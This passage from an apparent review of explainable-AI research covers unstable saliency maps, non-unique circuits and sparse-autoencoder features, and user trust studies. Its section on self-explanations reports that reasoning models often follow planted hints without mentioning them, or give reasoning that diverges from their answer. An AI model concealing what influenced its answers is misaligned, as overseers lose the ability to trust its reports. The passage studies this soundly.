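Ghorbani and colleagues don't think their results show that saliency methods are broken. If two nearly identical images have different saliency maps, the network does respond differently to small changes in one than in the other. The sine model and the tree are clear examples of this.

In other cases, the instability comes from the explanation method. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both score regions of an image using a network's internal features, and they differ only in how they weight those features. On the same images and the same network, ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ was about nine times as unstable as Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the Grad-CAM++ formula, which divides by a quantity that can come close to zero on this type of network.

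Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual measures of an explanation's robustness count the network's weaknesses as faults in the explanation method. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of one image, the network misclassified about half of the resulting images. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 percent. Because an explanation ought to change when the prediction does, they propose comparing explanations only for inputs that are close together and have close outputs for the predicted class.

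This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't show whether the instability comes from the explanation method or the model. The two applicants in the sine example have nearly equal outputs and opposite gradients, and Dombrowski and colleagues' manipulated images also kept almost the same outputs. The proposed measure would count the gradient as unstable in both cases, even though the gradient is correct. Kiourti and colleagues also weaken the condition by allowing a wide gap between outputs in their experiments.

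*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes another option, a measure that divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal representation of the input. If a small change to an image greatly alters that representation, a large change in the explanation is less suspicious.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model may want to see everything that influences its output, including erratic reactions to background noise. Someone who wants to understand what the model has learned about the world needs the features it uses consistently, so her explanation should perhaps be even more stable than the model. The size of the change in the input also matters. A gradient of −9 accurately describes the effect of the next few pounds of debt but is a poor guide to the effect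 of the next £1,000.

### Why advice sometimes has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no explanation method can always give usable advice on getting a different decision and also change smoothly with the input. A person who wants such advice may therefore need an unstable explanation.

Their running example is a website that checks whether profile pictures have enough contrast between the person and the background. It was inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. Let $x$ be the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person, and suppose the website accepts a picture if $x^2$ is at least 0.25, so the background must be at least 0.5 brighter or darker than the person. Suppose also that a user can change $x$ by at most 0.6.

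| Current $x$ | Brighten the background | Darken the background |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Needs 0.7: impossible | Needs 0.3 |
| −0.05 | Needs 0.55 | Needs 0.45 |
| 0.05 | Needs 0.45 | Needs 0.55 |
| 0.2 | Needs 0.3 | Needs 0.7: impossible |

An attribution gives useful advice if users can get accepted by brightening when the score is positive and darkening when it is negative. The score must therefore be negative at $x=-0.2$ and positive at $x=0.2$. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. A score of zero recommends no change, even though every user in between can get accepted by making a change.

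Each method therefore fails in one of two ways. SmoothGrad gives a score of $2x$, which changes smoothly but is zero at $x=0$, where the user most needs help. The nearest counterfactual always gives usable advice, but it jumps from "darken by 0.49" at $x=-0.01$ to "brighten by 0.49" at $x=0.01$.

For the general theorem, Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution $\phi_f(x)$ recourse sensitive if it points towards some input $y$ that the user can reach and that would satisfy her:

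$$\phi_f(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0$$

If no such input exists, the attribution may be anything. By "robust" they mean only that the attribution is continuous, so even a very steep change would count as robust. The theorem has four conditions:

- The user can move her features by a distance of up to some positive $\delta$. She may be free to change all of them, only a limited number, or only in certain directions.
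- Her satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
- For at least one output, she would be dissatisfied if it stayed the same but satisfied if it changed to some other value.
- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than $\delta$, and her constraints let her move along it.

Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

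Some models avoid this conflict. With a weighted-sum model, for example, the nearest acceptable application shifts gradually as the applicant's details change. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest counterfactual is continuous if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. The profile picture check doesn't meet this condition because it accepts −0.5 and 0.5 but not 0. They expect the conflict to arise for most non-trivial models, since it takes only two neighbouring groups of people who need to move in opposite directions.

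The advice jumps only at points where two counterfactuals are equally near, and these points are rare in a mathematical sense. But everyone close to such a point has near neighbours who get very different advice. Fokkema and colleagues would rather give up smoothness than usable advice, because the purpose of recourse is to provide advice.

They also suggest giving people every direction that would work. In the example, users at $x=-0.01$ and $x=0.01$ would both learn that they could brighten or darken the background, by almost the same amounts. The option to darken would disappear only above $x=0.1$, because it would then require a change of more than 0.6, the most a user can manage.

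## The same problems in explanations of language models

Researchers who want to explain a large language model's answer often look inside the network, or ask the model for its reasons, instead of scoring the words in the prompt. Three newer kinds of explanation are common:

- A circuit is a part of the network that supposedly carries out one behaviour, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence.
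- A sparse autoencoder feature is a recurring pattern in the network's internal activity, such as one that appears whenever a text contains a percentage. A small, separately trained network finds these patterns.
- A self-explanation is the model's own written account of its answer. It only loosely counts as post-hoc explanation, because no separate method produces it.

Circuits, features, and rule lists fitted to a model's outputs can all identify the wrong causes, be only one of several equally good explanations, or change when the input barely changes. Circuits and features still seem to have an advantage over rule lists, since researchers can switch off parts of the network and see what happens.

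### Many circuits in one small network

Researchers usually score a circuit by running it with the rest of the network removed and counting how often its output differs from the full network's. This circuit error is one minus fidelity, with the circuit as the explanation instead of the rule list.

A tiny network shows how two circuits can both score perfectly. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1. Its four neurons are

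$$N_1=\max(a-b,0),\quad N_2=\max(b-a,0),\quad N_3=a+b,\quad N_4=\max(a+b-1,0)$$

and it outputs 1 if $N_1+N_2+N_3-2N_4$ is above 0.5.

| $a$, $b$ | $N_1+N_2$ | $N_3-2N_4$ | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network still computes XOR when $N_3$ and $N_4$ are removed, by checking whether $a$ is on without $b$ or $b$ without $a$. It also computes XOR when $N_1$ and $N_2$ are removed instead, by checking whether at least one input is on but not both. The two circuits share no neurons and use different logic, and both have a circuit error of zero.

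A stricter test is to intervene on the full network. An analyst proposes an algorithm and matches each of its intermediate steps to some neurons. She then copies those neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

Both explanations of the four-neuron network fail this test. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0, and the analyst gives $N_1$ the value it has when both inputs are 0. The first algorithm predicts an output of 0, but the network still outputs 1 because of $N_3$. The second algorithm fails in the same way if she changes $N_3$ instead.

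But the stricter test doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and checked every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates, which makes about 45,500 explanations. When they applied the causal test to algorithms based on only two of the 56 XOR formulas that could fit in a network of that depth, they found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

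As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect match. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that left out a substantial part of the network. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

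However, when the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A language model does far more than four things, so it may have fewer spare circuits than a network trained only on XOR.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search the whole network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. They acknowledge that their networks and tasks are toys and that the problem might not arise in large language models. But they think anyone who expects it to disappear with scale should have to show why.

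*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives one reason the causal test is so easy to pass. If analysts can use any rule, however complicated, to match an algorithm's steps to a network's activity, then under fairly weak assumptions they can match any algorithm perfectly to any network. In experiments, complicated rules scored above 80 percent on the test even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A high score is therefore good evidence only if the rule is simple.

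### Circuits in real language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that perform the same task in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The main task for the model was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They searched for a circuit that could do this on its own, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

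Both circuits got every sentence right. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1 percent of all the connections in either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though it is roughly double the 46 or so connections that two random sets of these sizes would share.

They repeated the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in every circuit. They conclude that the task has no single underlying mechanism. But those 11 connections alone were enough to get more than 90 percent of the sentences right, and three of them were enough to get 86.7 percent right. The circuits therefore have more in common than the number of shared connections suggests.

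Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31 percent. When Chen and colleagues barred all three from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80 percent on the whole task. They did find good circuits that lacked these connections after splitting the sentences into two groups by the order in which the names first appear. So whether the three connections are essential depends on whether this counts as one task or two.

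Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, think that different circuits may not reflect different computations. They tested models on continuing a repeated sequence, where after A B C D and later A B C, the model should predict D. They varied only how common the tokens (words or parts of words) were in the model's training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models.

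The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common ones and contained different connections. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. From the differences in size and connections alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that the models copy rare words in a special way. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models that used separate components for two rules, and the tests told the rules apart. The tests could still have missed an advantage of less than one to three percentage points.

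On this account, the model has one way of copying, with some redundant connections, and the search method picks among those connections somewhat arbitrarily. This is reassuring about the model, but it means that any particular circuit diagram depends partly on those arbitrary choices. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

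They also found a flaw in how researchers commonly score circuits. Many tests keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search had discarded. Keeping the discarded connections raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones. A circuit's high score can therefore reflect a much larger part of the network than the diagram shows.

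Small changes to the input can also change which circuit a search finds. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in their sentences, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob, a standard search method returned different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, trace part of this to the basic measurement of a component's causal effect, which varies a lot from one input to another. Search methods then add further errors.

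A circuit that researchers have already found can be more stable. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested a circuit for the same name task on sentences with new places and objects, such as "restaurant" and "pen". The circuit still worked, and the average effect of switching off a single related feature fell only from 0.89 to 0.79 (in logits, the model's raw scores for possible next words). This is compatible with the instability that Chen and colleagues found, because a circuit can keep working on new sentences even if a fresh search on those sentences would return a different one.

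### Features that depend on the random seed

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, $h$. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

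Each number in $z$ measures how strongly one feature is active, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$, and the two $b$ terms are constants. Training makes $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$ while keeping few features active. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

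Reconstruction error measures an autoencoder's fidelity, as relative error does for a surrogate, and it is just as poor a guide to whether the explanation is unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds. They matched features across each pair and counted a match as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 30 percent of about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B had a counterpart in the other run, compared with 42 percent of about 33,000 features from the much smaller Pythia 160M.

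Some of the features without a counterpart were interpretable. One run on Pythia produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well when the feature would be active. The nearest feature in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. Even with nine runs, about 35 percent of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

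The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports training a dictionary of only 15 features with five seeds, and 93.3 percent of the features matched between runs. The type of autoencoder matters too. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older design, which penalises the total activity of the features, than with TopK, a popular design that keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each token.

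*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Switching off unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features were also rarer, and their labels more often described fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

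Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, cover much the same directions in every run. To see how this can happen, suppose one run learns the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another learns

$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

No direction in the second set has a cosine similarity above 2/3 with any in the first, so by the 0.7 standard the two runs have no directions in common. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so the runs describe the same part of the model's activity using different directions.

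This explains why the runs disagree, but a researcher who has labelled one of the three directions still can't treat the label as a fact about the model. Small average effects are not always reassuring, because someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour may be looking for a feature that is active in one text in ten thousand and would contribute almost nothing to the average error. Gerasimov and colleagues reduced the instability by pooling features from several runs and building a new dictionary from the ones that recur most. After a little extra training, the new dictionary reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as an ordinary one.

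### Features that vanish when the wording changes

A feature's label usually comes from texts that activate it strongly, so the label can look right even if the feature is inactive on many similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts like the ones that activated each feature. Many features with clear labels often failed to respond, even though human judges confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones. Across seven types of autoencoder, features in larger dictionaries responded less reliably on average.

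Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for the cause in TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2. They measured sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on a text is still active on a paraphrase of it. They varied the size of the dictionary and the number $k$ of features the autoencoder keeps, and found that for rare features, $k$ mattered far more:

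| Features kept ($k$) | Sensitivity of rare features | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

With a large $k$, the last few features kept are barely stronger than the first few left out, so a slight rewording can swap them. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1 percent dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6 percent of those farthest from it.

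Over the same range, the largest dictionary's reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89. A researcher who chose $k$ by that measure alone would have picked the autoencoder whose rare features were least stable. Huang and colleagues added a training term to address this instability. If a feature is active on a text, the term keeps it ranked above its closest competing features on a paraphrase of that text. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction error. Some of the cases where a feature still switches off may be harmless, because a feature that represents a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

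Changing one word in a text can change which features are active. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced single words with synonyms in texts given to three models. Only 66 to 73 percent of the most active features stayed the same. But when they tracked each text's five strongest features, none switched off, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that features far above the cutoff are safe from this. For full paraphrases in a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.63, where 1 would mean identical sets of features. An explanation that names a few strong features is therefore safer than one that lists every active feature.

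### Scores for features, checked by intervention

Even a stable feature with a good label may have no effect on the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends checking that removing the feature removes the behaviour, that activating it alone produces the behaviour, and that neither has unrelated effects.

Such experiments are slow for thousands of features, so it would help if SHAP could identify the important ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this with film reviews and GPT-2. They trained a small neural network to classify reviews as positive or negative from GPT-2's features, and scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of Gradient × Input. They then boosted 116 features one at a time and measured how much each boost changed GPT-2's preference for the word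 "wonderful" over "awful".

The rankings from the three methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. They had much weaker correlations with the measured effects:

| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two correlations of 0.28 were statistically significant. The scores weakly indicated which features mattered, but did not reliably show whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards the positive or the negative word. Agreement between the methods was again weak evidence that any of them was right.

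Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited reviews so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features whose activity changed when they added a positive or negative clause (0.792, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but barely better than guessing when they deleted the only emotional word (0.520).

SHAP's scores explain the small classifier, but the boosting experiment measured GPT-2, which may use the features differently. SHAP could therefore be perfectly faithful to the classifier and still fail the test. But researchers who score features this way generally want to learn about the language model, so the experiment tests the inference they would make. The experiment covers one small model and one task.

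### The model's own account

Self-explanations are the easiest of these explanations to obtain, since anyone can ask for one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help people, or other models, predict what a model will do. They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation, for example on whether a patient has heart disease. Another model then had to predict the first model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details. It made one prediction without seeing the explanation and one after reading it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

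$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the predictor's accuracies with and without the explanation, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30 percent.

All 18 models scored above zero, from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. By subject, average scores ranged from 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas to 42.8 percent for diabetes cases. Scores fell short of 100 percent partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6 percent, but even a predictor that knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8 percent.

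In 5 to 15 percent of cases, the explanation was so misleading that all five predictor models got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it preferred not to intervene when the groups were the same size. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

These scores are closer to fidelity than to faithfulness, the term Mayne and colleagues use, because they measure whether an explanation predicts outputs on realistic cases. If two details always changed together in those cases, an explanation that named the wrong one would score as well as one that named the right one.

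Mayne and colleagues do have evidence that a model's explanations of its own answers contain information that another model's explanations lack. They replaced each self-explanation with one that a model from a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) had written for the same answer to the same question. The self-explanations were more useful for prediction in every family of models, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but the substitutes were still about 90 percent as useful. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require access to how the first model had reached its answer, and two different accounts of an answer can be almost equally good for prediction.

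In other experiments, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as a note that the user favours one of the answers, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 models that write out their reasoning before answering, and collected 10,506 cases in which the answer matched the hint. It classed 55.4 percent of these as divergent, meaning that the reasoning didn't match the answer shown to the user. The rate ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 percent across models. Someone who reads only the final answer may therefore get a different account from someone who reads the reasoning.

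The reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of how DeepSeek-R1 solves logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of the hints that harmed its answers but fewer than 2 percent of those that helped. If that pattern holds generally, written reasoning is least informative when a model reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. *Lie to Me* also describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning, though that study used only one kind of hint.

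Mayne and colleagues object that hint experiments have fewer cases to study as models get better at ignoring misleading hints. This is a good reason to want another test, but it doesn't invalidate the evidence of omissions in cases where hints changed a model's answer.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Suppose a model judges heart disease mainly by age and chest pain, and occasionally by a hint about what the user wants to hear. An explanation that mentions only age and chest pain will usually predict the model's answers, but will be wrong in exactly the cases where a hint decided the answer. Self-explanations are therefore useful for learning how a model usually behaves, but they are much weaker evidence that nothing improper influenced a particular answer.

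### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to the problem of rival explanations. If an explanation lets people predict and control a model, it may not matter that other explanations would work equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which assume different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. Interpretability researchers have defended one method in a similar way. Critics objected that it might work by activating dormant pathways, which normally play no part in the behaviour, and its defenders answered that its explanations still helped people predict and control the model.

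Many researchers who study non-unique explanations accept some version of this view. Chen and colleagues say that their circuits remain meaningful and causally relevant, and Paulo and Belrose call a set of features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activity.

The reply is convincing for prediction, as long as someone has tested the explanation on the kinds of cases where it will be used. Control is harder. In GPT-2, removing any one of the three core connections barely affected the model's ability to complete the sentences, because the rest of the network could compensate. Someone who wants to remove an ability has to know which other parts of the network can produce it, or at least check that the ability is gone.

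The reply doesn't help with claims that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and so establish, for example, that it will never lie. But when 70 percent of the features in one run have no counterpart in the next, a dictionary may lack a feature for deception only because of the random seed.

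## What explanations do to people's trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can match a model's predictions while hiding the features the model uses. They then ran an experiment to test whether such an explanation leads people to trust a model they would reject if they could read the model itself.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment was about bail. Judges in the United States should release a defendant before trial only if they believe the defendant will neither flee nor commit another crime. The experiment used the records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts released between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each. Lakkaraju and Bastani also recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 said they knew the bail process in depth and 31 said they had at least some familiarity with it.

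### Three explanations of a bail model

The students first marked which of the 37 features a model should use and which it should leave out. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model they expected these students to reject. It is a two-level rule list that uses race and gender but neither of the two features the students wanted. One of its rules applies only to African American defendants and labels men who don't pay rent as risky. The model classified 83.28 percent of the defendants held back from training correctly. Because the model was readable, the researchers could show it to some of the students and learn what they thought of it when they could see all of its rules.

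The researchers produced the explanations by adapting MUSE, the algorithm that builds two-level rule lists. One change removes every candidate condition that mentions a forbidden feature. Another adds a bonus for each wanted feature that appears in the rules. Different settings gave three explanations of the same model, all with a fidelity above 97 percent. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations, chosen at random. They answered yes or no to whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, then gave their reasons.

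| What the student saw | Race and gender | Wanted features | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with wanted features only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' trust in the model depended on whether they saw race and gender among its features, and their written reasons confirm this. The explanation with both kinds of feature is also inaccurate, since it includes jail terms and missed court dates, which the model never uses. But the students who saw it judged the model much as those who saw the model itself did, so it didn't mislead them in Lakkaraju and Bastani's sense.

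The groups were small. The percentages fit groups of 11, 10, 10 and 9 people, which leaves one of the 41 students unaccounted for. On those numbers, only 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender trusted the model, compared with 15 of the 19 who did not. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference between 70 and 88 percent is only 7 people out of 10 against 8 out of 9, so the study gives little evidence that adding the expected features increases trust further. Lakkaraju and Bastani also report that the most successful explanation made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, but that ratio depends on the one person in the comparison group who trusted it. If there had been two such people, the ratio would have been about 4.9.

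A yes-or-no answer about one model is also a crude measure of trust, and none of the students faced the consequences of deploying it. They had already answered a survey about which features a model should avoid, which may have made them look out for race and gender. Most importantly, the researchers designed the explanations to mislead. The study therefore shows that a company could hide a model's use of race from people with legal training, but not how often ordinary explanation software would do this by accident.

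The researchers told every student beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal. Because every student got this warning, the study can't show whether it made a difference, but most students whose explanations didn't mention race still trusted the model. This isn't surprising, because a reader who knows that the rules may not be the model's real reasons still has no way of knowing that the real reasons include race.

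Letting people ask questions about the model worked better. The six students who had not taken the main test could use MUSE to explore the model. They could ask, for example, how it treats defendants of different races, and get a rule list organised by race. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a precise estimate, but if about 80 percent of such students would have trusted the model anyway, a result this low would occur less than once in 500 tries. The method requires users to know what to ask, and everyone in this study already had a relevant question in mind.

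### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies users who don't know which spurious correlation to look for. In its example, an engineer has to check a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its images.

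The researchers trained models to rely on a shortcut by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one chosen class. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to images from other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85 percent of its predictions switched to the chosen class, and as sound only if fewer than 10 percent switched for every signal.

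In the user study, 200 people judged models that identify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model themselves. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants then rated how likely they would be to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions:

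- SmoothGrad maps, which highlight influential pixels.
- TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user has to define in advance.
- The training images with the most influence on the prediction.

These are the median ratings:

| | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
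| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV leaned towards rejecting the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user doesn't already know about the shortcut. That slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad and TCAV, which lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 even without a warning, and left the sound model at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that got such a rating might well use the model. The influential training images didn't help at all by this measure, since sound and faulty models got the same rating.

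The researchers also used a computer to score how closely maps for hand X-rays matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On images containing the tag, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for a model that relied on it, and still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for a model that ignored it. Someone who checks whether a map highlights the tag could therefore reject a sound model.

Like the bail study, this experiment tests whether people can tell which features a model relies on, but nobody designed its explanations to mislead. The researchers did not measure fidelity, so the results don't show how users would respond if an explanation with a high fidelity score hid a model's shortcut.

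People may not object even when an explanation is plainly wrong. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants guessed people's ages from photographs with the help of a model. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated good explanations 5.37 on average, explanations of a model with a spurious shortcut 5.05, and random explanations 4.71. Most participants said the explanations seemed reasonable, even when the explanations obviously did not focus on faces. Faulty explanations also didn't significantly change how closely participants' guesses followed the model's, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference of about a year.

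*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) varied the fidelity of explanations directly. For the most accurate of three classifiers, people reported the same level of trust whether the explanation had high fidelity or was random, but they followed the classifier's recommendations more often when fidelity was high. A questionnaire about trust alone would therefore not have revealed this effect on reliance. People distrusted the least accurate classifier in every condition, regardless of the explanation.

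### Counterfactuals that readers take as advice

Even a faithful explanation can give people false beliefs about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise an imaginary friend who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine features, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse.

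One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these features and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group learned the same and also read a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then answered two main questions about each feature on a scale from 0 to 100: whether people with that feature tend to earn more, and whether Tom should acquire it in the hope of raising his salary.

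People who read the counterfactuals were more willing than either other group to recommend the changes. But their answers about which features go with a high salary did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about what *causes* a higher salary, not just about what predicts it. The increase in willingness was significant for the seven less plausible features taken together, such as the plant and the penthouse. It wasn't significant for an advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already considered good ways to earn more. The overall effect was small, with differences between groups accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in the answers.

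Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and gave half the groups a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a feature may go with a higher salary without causing it. For people who read counterfactuals, the note added that the explanations describe correlations too. Everyone given the note also saw a reminder of it before answering the questions about each feature. The note brought their recommendations down to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction.

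This warning may have worked because the participants advising Tom already knew enough to correct the mistake. Anyone who stops to think can see that an office plant won't raise a salary, and the note prompted the participants to do so. A similar warning didn't stop most of the bail students who saw no mention of race from trusting the model. Those students couldn't have worked out by thinking alone that the model used race. A warning is therefore more likely to help readers who already know something about the subject, and it can't replace information that the explanation leaves out.

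The AI system in these experiments was fictional, and participants had no reason to doubt that its counterfactuals were correct. The experiments therefore test only the inferences people make from a model's behaviour to causes in the real world.

### Believing wrong answers

Much of the research on explanations concerns overreliance, which means following a model when it is wrong. This is a different problem from believing a false account of how the model works. A perfectly faithful explanation can lead people to follow a bad prediction, and a misleading one can give them a false account of the model even when its prediction is correct.

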